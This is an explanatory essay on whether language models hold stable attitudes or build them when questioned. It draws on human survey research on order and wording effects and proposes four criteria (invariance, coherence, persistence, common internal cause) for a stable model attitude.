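# Do language models hold stable attitudes or construct them when questioned?

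## How a language model answers a question about values

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers adjust billions of numbers in the program until it predicts well what comes next in a vast collection of writing, then add a conversational interface. ChatGPT and Claude are built this way. Because these programs answer questions in ordinary language, researchers now give them the kinds of questionnaires that social scientists give to people. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) lists work that uses questionnaires to measure models' political bias, personality traits and psychometric profiles. Researchers often aim to compare a model's answers with those of human populations and infer whose opinions or values the model best represents (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*).

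Suppose a language model answers that it is wrong to keep animals in zoos. The answer may express an attitude the model already had, meaning a tendency to evaluate zoos favourably or unfavourably that shows across different questions about them. Or the model may form the evaluation when asked, from the wording of the question, the answer options and the earlier conversation. Psychologists who study people call this a constructed attitude. Which description fits language models, and what evidence could distinguish the two?

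If a model holds stable attitudes, a careful questionnaire helps predict how it will respond when other people raise the same subject in different words. If it constructs its answers when questioned, the result depends on the questionnaire as well as the model, and rewording the questions can produce a different "value" even though the model hasn't changed. Companies that check a model's values before release and researchers who rank models by their politics need to know which kind of result they have.

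### From the question to one token

Suppose a user asks a language model, "Is it wrong to keep animals in zoos? Answer Yes or No." The program running the model first cuts this text into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, which typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 entries (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). The program then turns each token into a list of numbers and runs a long series of calculations that update each list using information from the tokens before it. The numbers that govern these calculations, called weights, are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model.

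The last step gives every token in the vocabulary a score for how well it would continue the text. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. The probability of a token with score *z* is *e*^(*z*/τ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens, where τ is a setting called the temperature. The lower the temperature, the more probable the top-scoring token. For example, if "Yes" scores 2.0, "No" scores 1.0 and all other tokens score low enough to ignore, the probability of "Yes" is 0.88 at temperature 0.5, 0.73 at temperature 1 and 0.62 at temperature 2.

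The program then picks one token. Usually it draws at random according to the probabilities (sampling). It can also take the most probable token every time (greedy decoding), which means the same input always gives the same output. Under greedy decoding, a model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.73 and one that gives it 0.99 both always answer "Yes", so it is hard to tell from a single answer how much more probable "Yes" was than the alternatives. For a longer reply, the program adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

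In this procedure, the model calculates its answer afresh rather than looking up an entry that reads "zoos: against". This does not prove that the attitude is constructed. The model also calculates its answer to "Is Paris the capital of France?" afresh each time, and that answer stays the same in almost any wording because training has fixed the fact in the weights. It is uncertain whether the weights hold an evaluation of zoos in a similar way.

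### Instruction tuning and persona prompts

A base model has only learned to predict text. It may respond to the zoo question with an answer or with another question, since lists of questions are common in its training data. Developers turn it into an instruction-tuned model by training it further on pairs of instructions and suitable responses, as *Iterative Learning of Computable Phenotypes for Treatment Resistant Hypertension* (2025) explains. The models behind chat products have had this extra training, so their answers to value questions reflect both the original text and the developer's choices about how an assistant should respond. A researcher can separate the two influences by putting the same questions to a base model and to its instruction-tuned version.

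Instructions in the conversation also shape the answer. A system prompt is a standing instruction placed before the user's first message. It is often used as a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a described person or kind of person. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, asked models to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, also used a survey respondent as the persona and added the year of the original poll. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, described thousands of real survey participants to the models, one at a time.

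A persona makes the answer harder to interpret. If the prompt describes a retired farmer and the model answers "No", the answer may be a good prediction about retired farmers without showing what the model would say without the description. Ahnert and colleagues say explicitly that they want to simulate human respondents, not evaluate the model itself. Studies of model "values" sometimes use the same prompts, which makes it easy to confuse the two goals.

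### A conversation is text that the model reads again

Answering a question does not change a language model's weights, whereas a person remembers having answered. When the user sends a second message, the model receives the whole conversation again: the system prompt, the first question, its first answer and the new question. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for software developers, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the developer sends the full history with every request. (A trial feature can instead keep the history on Anthropic's servers for a few minutes.) Services often store intermediate calculations for unchanged text, which saves time but gives the model no memory beyond the text.

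The earlier answers in a conversation do not have to be the model's own. According to Anthropic's guide, developers may write the assistant's earlier turns themselves. Researchers use this to create a committed answer, which they write into the conversation for the model to read before the next question. They can then change "Yes" to "No" and keep everything else identical, which no experimenter can do with a person's past.

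Armstrong tested whether a yes/no answer earlier in a conversation affects how a model answers a related question. For each of 120 topics, including sports, foods, animals and social groups, Armstrong wrote six yes/no questions and paired them in both orders, making 3,600 pairs. A model might read "Is chess a sport?", then the answer "Yes" or "No", then "Is chess physically demanding?" Each conversation had two versions, which differed only in the one-token answer to the first question. Across 22 models, changing that token shifted the answers to the second question, although nothing in the conversation asked the model to be consistent.

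### Three ways to obtain a distribution of answers

Much of the evidence on stable and constructed attitudes concerns how often a model gives each answer, so researchers need a distribution, such as 73% "Yes" and 27% "No". In a poll, many people each answer once, and the percentages are the shares who gave each answer. For a model, researchers can use at least three other kinds of distribution instead.

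The most direct alternative to drawing a random answer is to read the next-token probabilities themselves. In the standard method, described by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the researcher writes out the question, lists the options under the letters A, B and so on, ends the prompt with "Answer:", and reads the probability of each letter as the next token. These probabilities rarely add up to one, so the researcher rescales them until they do. For example, if the labels are "Yes" and "No" and a model gives 0.55 to "Yes", 0.20 to "No" and 0.25 to other openings such as "It depends", the rescaled probability of "Yes" is 0.55/0.75, or 73%. Rescaling hides the probability given to other openings, so careful studies report it. In Kang's test, it was at most about two parts in ten million.

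The 73% describes how one model responds to one prompt, so it isn't really a poll result, and the other 27% doesn't represent a group of people who disagree. If 73% of a population firmly believe that zoos are wrong and the rest firmly disagree, every person will give the same answer when asked again. But two independent draws from a model that gives this answer with probability 0.73 will differ 39% of the time (2 × 0.73 × 0.27). Kang points out that treating token probabilities as a response distribution is an assumption that researchers have to check. In Kang's own test, the model usually gave nearly all the probability to one answer, a condition called saturation. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) similarly reports that models' probabilities are usually concentrated on a few answers far more than human opinion is.

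Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the first token they produce is not the answer. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* states that token probabilities and the temperature setting are available only with reasoning switched off, and Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* states that reasoning on that model cannot be switched off. Kang and Armstrong both used models whose weights anyone can download, so they could control these settings. Those models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones (Kang's had 4 billion weights and Armstrong's at most about 73 billion), so the results may not apply to the larger models.

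The researcher can instead ask the model the same question in a hundred fresh conversations and count the answers. For a one-word answer at temperature 1, this should give the same distribution as reading the probabilities, apart from random variation. Kang confirmed this in spot checks on two question pairs, with 200 samples for each order of the questions. At other temperatures, the two methods give different results. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) describes a version with five samples at temperature 0.7. That temperature would turn our model's 0.73 into 0.81, and five samples can only measure an answer's share in steps of 20 percentage points.

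Asking a model the same question about zoos many times produces answers that resemble poll results, but they all come from the same model, which has no memory of its earlier answers. The answers vary because each is sampled at random. In a model that reasons first, the sampling also determines which considerations the model writes down before answering, so the spread reflects both indecision about zoos and variation in which considerations come up. This is relevant here because a constructed attitude is supposed to depend on which considerations come up.

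Some studies vary the respondent by changing the persona or the model. Ahnert and colleagues took the attributes of 4,270 participants in an American election survey, prompted models with each description, and averaged the predicted votes within groups such as women or the residents of a state. This method is the closest to a poll, but the researcher supplies the descriptions that make the respondents differ, and one set of weights produces all the answers. The spread therefore shows how the model's answers vary with the description of a person. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) reports that simulated respondents in earlier studies drifted towards typical answers and varied far less than real people.

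Polling different models avoids relying on a single set of weights, but the models are a poor sample of any wider population. Developers train them on overlapping text, and several may be versions of the same product. If 30 of 40 models answer "Yes", the result applies only to the models that companies happened to release.

Some researchers skip all three methods and ask the model to write down a percentage for each option. These percentages can differ greatly from how often the model itself chooses each option. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compared the two for a model choosing flight destinations. On a measure that is zero when two distributions are identical, the gap was 0.64 at a low temperature and 0.61 at temperature 1. Apparently, a model can repeatedly choose the same city while estimating that many travellers go elsewhere.

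The method used to collect a model's answers can change the results considerably. Ahnert and colleagues compared eight methods using 32 million simulated answers. Making the model write out one of the permitted options, instead of reading its first-token probabilities, raised its accuracy in predicting individual votes by 0.24 on a 2017 German survey and by 0.15 on an American one (on a scale from 0 to 1). Two studies may therefore report different "opinions" for the same model only because they collected its answers differently.

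### Order effects

An order effect occurs when the answers to a question change depending on whether it comes before or after another question. Pollsters have long known of such effects in people. In a 1997 Gallup poll, more respondents called Bill Clinton honest when they had first answered the same question about Al Gore.

An invented example shows how to calculate an order effect for a model. When the zoo question comes first, the model answers "Yes" with probability 0.73. In a new conversation, the researcher first asks, "Do animals have a right to live free?", and the model answers "Yes" with probability 0.80. The probability of then answering "Yes" to the zoo question is 0.95 after a "Yes" and 0.45 after a "No". Weighting these two probabilities by how often each first answer occurs gives 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.45 = 0.85. The order effect on the zoo question is 0.85 − 0.73, a rise of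 12 percentage points.

Both figures come from the same model weights, whereas with people they have to come from different respondents, because a person can answer a question for the first time only once. The effect also depends on the questions sharing a conversation. Kreutner and colleagues distinguish questionnaires that put each question in a new conversation from those that ask the questions in sequence or all in one message. In the first format, the model never sees the other questions, so their order cannot affect its answers. Its answers can therefore look perfectly steady in that format, yet move by 12 points when the same questions share a conversation.

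## Retrieved and constructed attitudes in research on people

Survey researchers were asking whether answers reflect real attitudes long before anyone could question a language model. The same person may favour a policy in one interview and oppose it in the next, or accept it under one name and reject it under another. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and in some of them the person had an attitude all along.

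### Four accounts of a survey answer

Suppose a pollster asks Maria whether it is wrong to keep animals in zoos. Perhaps she made up her mind years ago, and she recalls that evaluation and reports it (exact retrieval). Or she has a stored evaluation but reports it with some error, because she misreads the question, isn't sure what "wrong" covers or ticks the wrong box (noisy retrieval). She may have no single evaluation of zoos in memory, only a mix of considerations, such as an elephant she once saw pacing its cage and a breeding programme she read about, and answer from the few that come to mind (sampling). Or answering may create a new evaluation, which can then influence what she says next (creation).

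| Account | The same question again | The same meaning in new words | Another question first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact retrieval | Same answer, unless the person has changed their mind | Same answer | Same answer |
| Noisy retrieval | Answers scatter around a fixed point | More scatter, or a steady shift if one wording is easier to agree with | A shift only if the earlier question alters how people read the next one or use the scale |
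| Sampling | Answers vary most among people with mixed considerations | Answers move towards whatever the wording brings to mind | Answers move towards whatever the earlier question brought to mind |
| Creation | Later answers follow the one already given | Answers need not agree | Answering the earlier question has an effect that merely reading it does not |

Sampling and creation both produce constructed attitudes. But sampling still involves a latent state, an unobserved variable that exists before the question and helps determine the answers to many questions. Maria's store of considerations is such a state, so showing that she put her answer together on the spot doesn't show that no latent state influenced it.

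*The Psychology of Survey Response* (Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski, 2000) divides answering into four steps: a person understands the question, retrieves relevant information, forms a judgment and fits that judgment to the answer options. An answer can change at any step. If Maria takes "zoos" to include roadside menageries in one interview but not in the next, her answers may differ even though her attitude has not changed. *Question order effects* (Höhne and Goerres, 2023) associates order effects with retrieval and judgment, the steps where sampling and creation would occur.

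### Non-attitudes and the measurement-error reply

The political scientist Philip Converse studied people who answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), he reported that on several issues people's answers in one interview poorly predicted their answers in the next. On whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, the 1956 answers predicted the 1960 answers about as well as they predicted the 1958 answers. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1956 answers would have predicted the 1960 answers less well. Converse concluded that a minority had fixed opinions on this issue and that everyone else answered more or less at random. Answers from people who have no opinion became known as non-attitudes. In a review of this research in *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues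 (2026) note that people may give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

Christopher Achen replied in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) that the same data could come from people who all have stable opinions, if the questions measure those opinions badly. An invented example shows how hard it is to tell the two explanations apart. On an issue that splits the public evenly, suppose 30% of people never change their answer and the other 70% toss a coin each time. Or suppose everyone has a fixed opinion and reports it correctly 77% of the time. Either way, two answers from the same person match 65% of the time (a correlation of 0.3), however many years apart they are. A third interview doesn't help distinguish the explanations, since people who have given the same answer twice repeat it with probability 0.73 in both cases.

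Telling these two explanations apart takes a fourth interview. Among people who switched sides between the first two interviews, the third and fourth answers will match only half the time if these people answer at random, but 65% of the time if they hold fixed opinions and report them unreliably.

In *The Strength of Issues*, Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) averaged many questions on the same broad subject, such as moral issues or the government's role in the economy. Averaging helps because errors in separate answers tend to cancel out. If one question has a correlation of *r* between two interviews, and the questions are equally good measures with independent errors, the average of *k* questions has a correlation of *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). When *r* is 0.3, averaging five questions gives a correlation of 0.68, and averaging twenty gives 0.90. In the surveys, stability rose steadily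 with the number of questions and could approach that of party identification, one of the most stable measures in American polling. The averaged scores also predicted people's votes far better than single questions did.

These results are strong evidence for a latent state, but they don't show that everybody has one. The formula gives the same figures for the coin-tossing public, as long as the firm 30% are the same people on every question and always lean the same way. Achen also found that the amount of error in people's answers had little to do with how educated they were or how closely they followed politics. This is stronger evidence on this point, because a theory of non-attitudes predicts much steadier answers from the well informed. Still, a person can have a stable leaning on economic policy in general and no view about who should run the power stations.

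### Answers from whatever comes to mind

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, argued that most people hold conflicting ideas about most political issues, rather than one fixed opinion or none. In their model, people answer a survey question from whichever ideas come to mind at that moment, which depends partly on chance and partly on what they have recently heard or thought about.

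Suppose Maria's store holds ten considerations about zoos, six against and four in favour. Three come to mind at random, and she answers with the majority. She will then call zoos wrong with probability 80/120, or 67%, and will give the same answer in two separate interviews only 56% of the time. Now suppose the pollster first asks about saving endangered species, which guarantees that one of the three considerations is favourable. She will call zoos wrong only if the other two are both unfavourable, which has probability 15/36, or 42%. The order effect is 25 percentage points, although her store has not changed.

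If people sample considerations, averaging Maria's answers over many interviews would still show that she leans against zoos, just as it would if she had a stored opinion and reported it with error. The high correlations that Ansolabehere and colleagues found therefore count against pure non-attitudes, but they don't distinguish noisy retrieval from sampling. Looking at whose answers change might help. If people sample, those with considerations on both sides should change their answers most, and Zaller and Feldman found this pattern when they asked respondents to talk about what had come to mind. If answers changed only because questions were badly written, there would be no particular reason to expect this pattern.

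Tests of wording have had more mixed results. *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response* (Zaller, 1990) varied the arguments that accompanied policy questions. This shifted support in two of the four issue areas, and there was only modest evidence that including arguments made answers more stable. Zaller later revised the theory to account for attitudes that political leaders find harder to shape, which the earlier model had overlooked.

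Some wording effects are very large. In a well-known American study, 23% of people agreed that the country was spending too little on "welfare", while 64% said the same about "assistance to the poor". *Attitudes towards assisted dying are influenced by question wording and order* (Magelssen, Supphellen and colleagues, 2016) cites that example and reports an experiment with 3,050 Norwegians. One version of the questionnaire stated in a single abstract sentence that doctors should be allowed to help people with an incurable chronic disease to die. The other described a patient whose great suffering could not be sufficiently relieved. Average agreement on a five-point scale was 2.84 for the abstract version and 3.67 for the version describing a patient.

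These figures fit sampling, since a suffering patient brings sympathetic considerations to mind. But the patient's story also contains information that the abstract sentence lacks: the suffering is severe, treatment has failed, the patient has asked for help and the doctor has thought carefully. Someone with a fixed view that assisted dying is acceptable only under those conditions would agree with the story version but not the abstract one. Similarly, the word "welfare" may make an American think of particular programmes. A difference in answers between two wordings is evidence against a stored attitude only if both versions are about the same thing.

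### Preference reversals

Gambles avoid that difficulty, because two bets remain exactly the same however an experimenter asks about them. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, both psychologists, first reported preference reversals in laboratory experiments in 1971, and in 1973 they published a replication with gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. One pair of bets from the casino was as follows:

- Bet A: an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24.
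- Bet B: a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5.

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average: 11 − 2 for A, and about 13.2 − 4.2 for B. When choosing between them, the gamblers picked each about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they asked more for B about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen A, 87% put a higher price on B.

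It is hard to tell whether a gambler prefers A or B if they choose A over B but value A at 8 chips and B at 14. If the gambler is willing to buy and sell at those prices, a dealer could offer to swap the gambler's B for A, buy A for 8 chips and sell B back for 14. The gambler would hold B again and be 6 chips poorer.

Random error cannot easily explain this, since it should produce reversals in both directions. The casino figures imply that only about 11% of those who chose B put a higher price on A, while 87% of those who chose A put a higher price on B. The usual explanation is that people use different methods for the two tasks. When they price a bet, they start from the number of chips they could win and adjust too little for the poor odds. When they choose between bets, they give more weight to the odds of winning. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic concluded more generally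 that people often have no preference before they are asked, and that they then construct one by a method that depends on the task.

A defender of stored preferences can reply that one of the two methods is biased. Perhaps the choice reflects what the gambler wants and the price distorts it. That would be noisy retrieval with a systematic error. But the bets alone provide no independent way to tell which response is correct.

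Query theory describes in more detail how people construct a value. *Aspects of Endowment* (Johnson, Häubl and Keinan, 2007) uses it to explain why people who own something usually ask more for it than others would pay. According to the theory, people value an object by asking themselves a series of questions, and earlier questions bring up more thoughts, partly because those thoughts interfere with answering later questions. Owners first ask why they should keep the object, and buyers first ask why they should keep their money. The researchers had people list their thoughts and scored the order from −1 (all reasons for a lower value first) to 1 (all reasons for a higher value first). Owners averaged 0.62 and non-owners 0.26. When the researchers told people to start with the kind of reason they would normally consider second, the price gap shrank or disappeared. Changing the order, which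 is the proposed cause, therefore changed the values people gave, and this supports construction better than a price gap alone.

Itamar Simonson, who studies consumer choice, thinks researchers have taken such findings too far. In *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* (2008), he argues that many of the experiments involve values that are hard to judge in isolation, so people rely on whatever comparison they are given. He also argues that people may have inherent preferences for things they have never encountered. For example, someone who has never tasted coriander may already be disposed to dislike it. They may construct a prediction when answering a questionnaire, but the disposition was there beforehand, and they will discover it when they taste coriander.

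### Experiments on giving an intermediate judgment

Most of these findings show that context affects an answer, but not that answering changes the person. White, Pothos and Busemeyer (2014), in *Sometimes it does hurt to ask*, designed experiments to isolate the effect of answering. Students saw pairs of invented adverts, one with a pleasant picture and one with an unpleasant one, and rated how the second advert made them feel, from 1 (very unhappy) to 9 (very happy). Half of the time they also rated the first advert before they saw the second. The adverts appeared in the same order with and without this extra rating, so their order alone can't explain a difference in the final rating.

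| Experiment | Students | Unpleasant advert second: rating without / with an earlier rating | Pleasant advert second: rating without / with an earlier rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 54 | 4.34 / 4.04 | 4.60 / 4.94 |
| 2 | 20 | 4.36 / 3.81 | 5.60 / 6.63 |
| 3 | 41 | 2.60 / 2.43 | 5.52 / 6.29 |

In the first experiment, the second advert combined the new picture with the one the students had just seen. Rating the first advert made the reaction to the second more extreme in all six comparisons. The effects were mostly small, and the drop from 2.60 to 2.43 was just short of significance at the usual threshold on a two-sided test. White and colleagues had predicted the direction of the effect from a model that uses the probability rules of quantum mechanics, in which giving an answer changes the state that produced it.

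They also considered whether the first rating serves only as a number to compare against. In the third experiment, some students saw a random rating of the first advert that they believed came from another participant. These ratings barely correlated with the students' own ratings of the second advert.

Answering therefore seems to have an effect beyond that of looking, which could arise in at least two ways. The students may have had no definite feeling about the first advert until they had to report one, as the creation account holds. Or they may have had the feeling as soon as they saw the picture, and rating it drew their attention to how pleasant it was, so that the unpleasant one looked worse by comparison. The final ratings would be the same in either case.

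In *The cost of asking*, White, Pothos and Jarrett (2020) looked for the effect in four workplace surveys with 868 participants from 84 organisations. Everyone rated their unit's strategy twice on a seven-point scale, with 88 other questions in between. Before one rating they only thought about the general state of their organisation, and before the other they also rated it. In the first survey, people who rated the organisation above the strategy gave the strategy 4.46 after the extra rating and 5.15 without it. People who rated the organisation below the strategy gave the strategy 5.91 after the extra rating and 5.35 without it.

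Here the effect may be partly or wholly an artefact, because the researchers sorted people into these groups using one of the two strategy ratings that they then compared. Suppose an employee always rates the organisation 5, but rates the strategy 4, 5 or 6 at random. If the strategy rating that follows the organisation question is 4, the employee joins the group with the lower strategy ratings. The employee's other strategy rating will still average 5, so the group shows a one-point drop that no question caused. White and colleagues deny that the sorting creates the result, but their simulation starts with a real effect and tests whether it would remain detectable in noisy data, not whether noise alone could produce one. The success of their quantum model doesn't settle the matter either, because an older model, in which people adjust a belief step by step, fitted the data about equally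 well.

*Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making* (Wojciechowski, White and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem because the researchers fixed in advance which way the evidence pointed. They gave summaries of six real criminal cases to 40 judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 laypeople in Poland. One half of each summary suggested guilt and the other half innocence. Participants rated the defendant's guilt at the end of each summary and, in three of the six cases, also halfway through. The halfway rating made the final one more extreme in the direction of the later evidence (*p* = 0.004). There was also a clear order effect, with later evidence counting for more. Judges were not significantly less prone to either effect than laypeople.

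The participants read the cases at home, so nobody could check that they followed the order, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance. When the researchers repeated the study with students in a laboratory, both effects appeared in the first session. The students returned three weeks later for slightly altered versions of the same cases, and only the order effect recurred, possibly because many of them recognised the cases.

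### Strong attitudes and an order experiment that found no effect

Jon Krosnick and other psychologists call an attitude strong if it lasts, resists persuasion and guides what a person thinks and does. Some attitudes clearly meet this description, but there is little evidence that question order and wording affect only the weak ones. In *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects* (1988), Krosnick and Howard Schuman found that people who felt strongly about an issue, or were certain of their view, were mostly as susceptible to changes in the questions as everyone else. The main exception was that people with less intense feelings were more likely to choose a middle option when the survey offered one.

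Order effects are also far from universal. Höhne and Goerres asked 874 members of a German online panel whether they would endorse government support for others in Germany, and whether they would endorse European Union support for others in the EU, even if they did not benefit themselves. A random half got the question about Germany first. The share who strongly agreed with support in Germany was 60.9% when that question came first and 56.7% when it came second. For the EU, the shares were 51.3% and 55.7%. The distribution of answers to each question did not differ significantly between the two orders (*p* = 0.43 and 0.50).

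The researchers suggest that people have firm attitudes on this subject, but say they have no evidence for this explanation. Other explanations are possible. With about 430 people in each group, the margin of error on these differences is between six and seven percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a shift as large as the seven-point rise for Clinton in the 1997 Gallup poll. The sample was also highly educated. And the sampling account doesn't imply an order effect for every pair of questions, because swapping two questions should make little difference if both bring the same considerations to mind.

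### Evidence that separates measurement error from construction

Unstable answers from individuals fit every account except exact retrieval, so they are weak evidence for construction. A difference between two large, randomly assigned groups is better evidence, because random errors cancel out in the group averages. Magelssen and colleagues reversed the order of their questions while keeping the wording identical. Average agreement with assisted dying for people who are merely tired of life was 2.21 when that question came early and 1.82 when it followed the questions about serious illness. The sample was large enough that random individual errors cannot account for this gap.

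Question order could still cause a systematic error in how people use the response scale. For example, someone who has strongly agreed that a dying patient may ask for help might give a lower rating on the next question only to show that the two cases differ. Researchers can test this by adding a measure that doesn't use the same scale, such as a vote or a donation. If question order also changes how people vote or donate, it has probably affected more than their use of the scale.

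Errors in an earlier rating can also look like a change of attitude. Psychologists have often reported that people like an option more after choosing it. But someone who accidentally gives a favourite picture a low rating may still choose it, and their next rating will rise simply because they don't repeat the mistake. *Action and Valence Modulate Choice and Choice-Induced Preference Change* describes a control for this. In one condition, people rated pictures, chose between them and rated them again. In the other, they gave both ratings before choosing, so the choice could not have caused any change in the ratings. Ratings of the chosen pictures rose significantly more when the choice came before the second rating (*p* < 0.001), and noise in the first rating doesn't explain that extra rise.

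Researchers can also repeat a question after asking a different one. Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, did this with 325 people and 12 sets of issues, and found support for the prediction that a related question in between makes the repeated answer less certain. This is hard to explain as noisy retrieval if the errors are independent of what the person has just been asked. But people also remember their answers, and the question in between may weaken that memory as well as unsettle the attitude.

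Ghafouri and colleagues list four signs of a genuine preference: it stays the same over time, doesn't change when the question is reworded with the same meaning, predicts what the person does, and fits with related attitudes. They then examined the kind of ratings of AI answers that developers use to train language models. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

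Passing all four tests is good evidence of a latent state, but it doesn't show that the state is a single stored evaluation. A person with nine considerations against zoos and one in favour would pass them easily while constructing each answer on the spot. To tell sampling from noisy retrieval here, researchers have to change which considerations come to mind, as Johnson and colleagues did, and see whether the evaluation changes.

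## What a stable attitude would be in a language model

Maria can put her answer about zoos together on the spot and still draw on considerations she held before the pollster called. A language model's weights also exist before any question, and they determine how it turns any text into probabilities for the next token. In one sense, then, everything about a model is stable, but fixed weights are not enough for a stable attitude. A model that calls zoos wrong when the question mentions "captivity" and acceptable when it mentions "conservation" has weights as fixed as those of a model that opposes zoos in any wording. So does a network with random weights that outputs gibberish.

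Calculating every answer afresh does not prove that a model constructs its attitudes, since it also does this when it names the capital of France. Every language model has fixed weights and calculates afresh, whether its answers about zoos stay the same or change with each rewording, so neither fact can show whether a particular model holds stable attitudes or constructs them.

### Four criteria

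A definition of a stable attitude is useful only if some models fail to meet it. A model has a stable attitude towards zoos to the extent that it meets four criteria: invariance, coherence, persistence and a common internal cause.

Invariance means giving the same answer to questions that differ only in ways that should not matter. Such differences include which answer is labeled A and which B, the choice between synonyms, and whether an exchange about soup recipes came first. A model fails if it calls zoos wrong only when "wrong" is option A. People can disagree about which changes should not matter. For example, the Norwegian questionnaire that described a suffering patient added facts as well as evoking sympathy.

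Coherence means that a model's answers to different questions are consistent with a single evaluation. Other things being equal, a model that opposes zoos should be less willing to suggest one for a school trip and should rate a sanctuary above a new elephant enclosure. The model is incoherent if it calls zoos wrong when asked directly but its other advice shows no sign of that view.

Persistence means that the evaluation lasts through a conversation unless something relevant, such as a good argument, changes it. This is hard to test because the model rereads its earlier answers. If it opposes zoos in its second reply and its twentieth, it may only be repeating the transcript. A researcher can test persistence better by first mentioning zoos late in the conversation, or by inserting into the transcript an answer that clearly takes the side opposite to the model's usual one. The model fails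 if small talk shifts its evaluation, or if it adopts whichever answer the researcher inserted.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a case in which nothing persists except the text. A user asks a model to think of an object and tries to guess it in twenty yes/no questions. The model doesn't settle on an object. It gives answers that fit its earlier ones, and when the user gives up, it names something that fits them all. If the user has the program generate that last reply again, the model will sometimes name a different object. (A model that can write hidden notes could avoid this by recording an object at the start.)

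Researchers can test an attitude, such as a model's view of zoos, by regenerating its answer many times from the same point in a conversation. If the answers vary, random sampling determined which one the model gave. If they all agree, the answer was settled before sampling, but either the weights or something earlier in the conversation could have settled it.

The last criterion, a common internal cause, requires a state inside the model that helps determine its answers to many questions about zoos, so that changing this state would change those answers together. Survey researchers infer similar latent states in people, but in a model researchers can look for them directly in its calculations. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes conditions that an internal representation must meet to count as belief-like. A model fails the common-cause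 criterion if unrelated mechanisms produce its verdict on zoos and its travel advice, even if both disfavour zoos. A state that turns every answer into "No" doesn't qualify either, because it isn't specific to zoos.

### Five hard cases

| Case | Invariance | Coherence | Persistence | Common cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A memorised stock reply | Yes, for direct questions | Not beyond direct questions | Yes | Only for direct questions |
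| A model that always picks option A | No | No | Only for the letter | A habit about letters |
| A view that reverses with the persona | Within each persona | Within each persona | Until the persona changes | Possible |
| A mixture of consistent orderings | In the long-run percentages | Within each ordering | If one ordering lasts | Several |
| A procedure that builds the same answer every time | Yes | Yes, if it handles related questions | Yes | The procedure itself |

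Suppose a developer trains a model to answer every direct question about zoos with "People disagree, and I don't take a side," and the model gives this reply however the question is worded and throughout a conversation. If it also steers families away from zoos whenever it plans a holiday, it has an attitude that the reply conceals. But if its other behaviour is neutral, it has only learned to give the reply. Training in a stock reply can also have side effects. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) warn in *The Persona Selection Model* that training an assistant to deny having moral status might teach the model that the assistant is lying.

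A model that always picks option A calls zoos wrong under one label mapping and acceptable under the other. If a researcher uses both mappings equally often and reports only the average, this model scores 50%. A model that is ambivalent about zoos, and gives each answer half the time under either mapping, also scores 50%. Reporting the results for each mapping separately makes the two models easy to distinguish.

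Milder biases can coexist with an attitude. Suppose a model calls zoos wrong with probability 0.95 when "wrong" is option A and 0.65 when it is option B. The log-odds (the natural logarithm of the probability divided by one minus the probability) are 2.94 and 0.62. Their average, 1.78, measures the lean against zoos and corresponds to a probability of 0.86. Half their difference, 1.16, measures the bias towards option A. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar correction to models' choices between tasks, because several of its 20 models had a large bias towards one position. The method assumes that the lean and the bias add together on the log-odds scale.

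A model can be similarly biased towards particular words. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked "Is 3 + 5 = 8?", concluded in its reasoning that the sum was correct, answered "No", and then corrected itself. They attribute this to a strong bias towards "No" on yes/no questions about basic arithmetic. A model with the same bias on questions about zoos would answer "No" when asked whether zoos are wrong and also when asked whether they are acceptable.

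The view a model expresses can reverse with the persona it is given. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, had seven models rate Standard Dutch and Straattaal, a street variety that borrows from Sranan, Moroccan languages, Papiamento and English. When told to answer as someone who speaks Straattaal, every model rated it more positively than Standard Dutch. When the models were told to answer as non-speakers instead, the average gap between the two ratings shifted by 68 points towards Standard Dutch, on scales from 0 to 100. With neither instruction, the gap was 12 points from the gap under the non-speaker persona and 56 from the gap under the speaker persona. Each persona's ratings may be steady, so whether the reversal counts as instability depends on whose attitude the researcher wants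 to measure.

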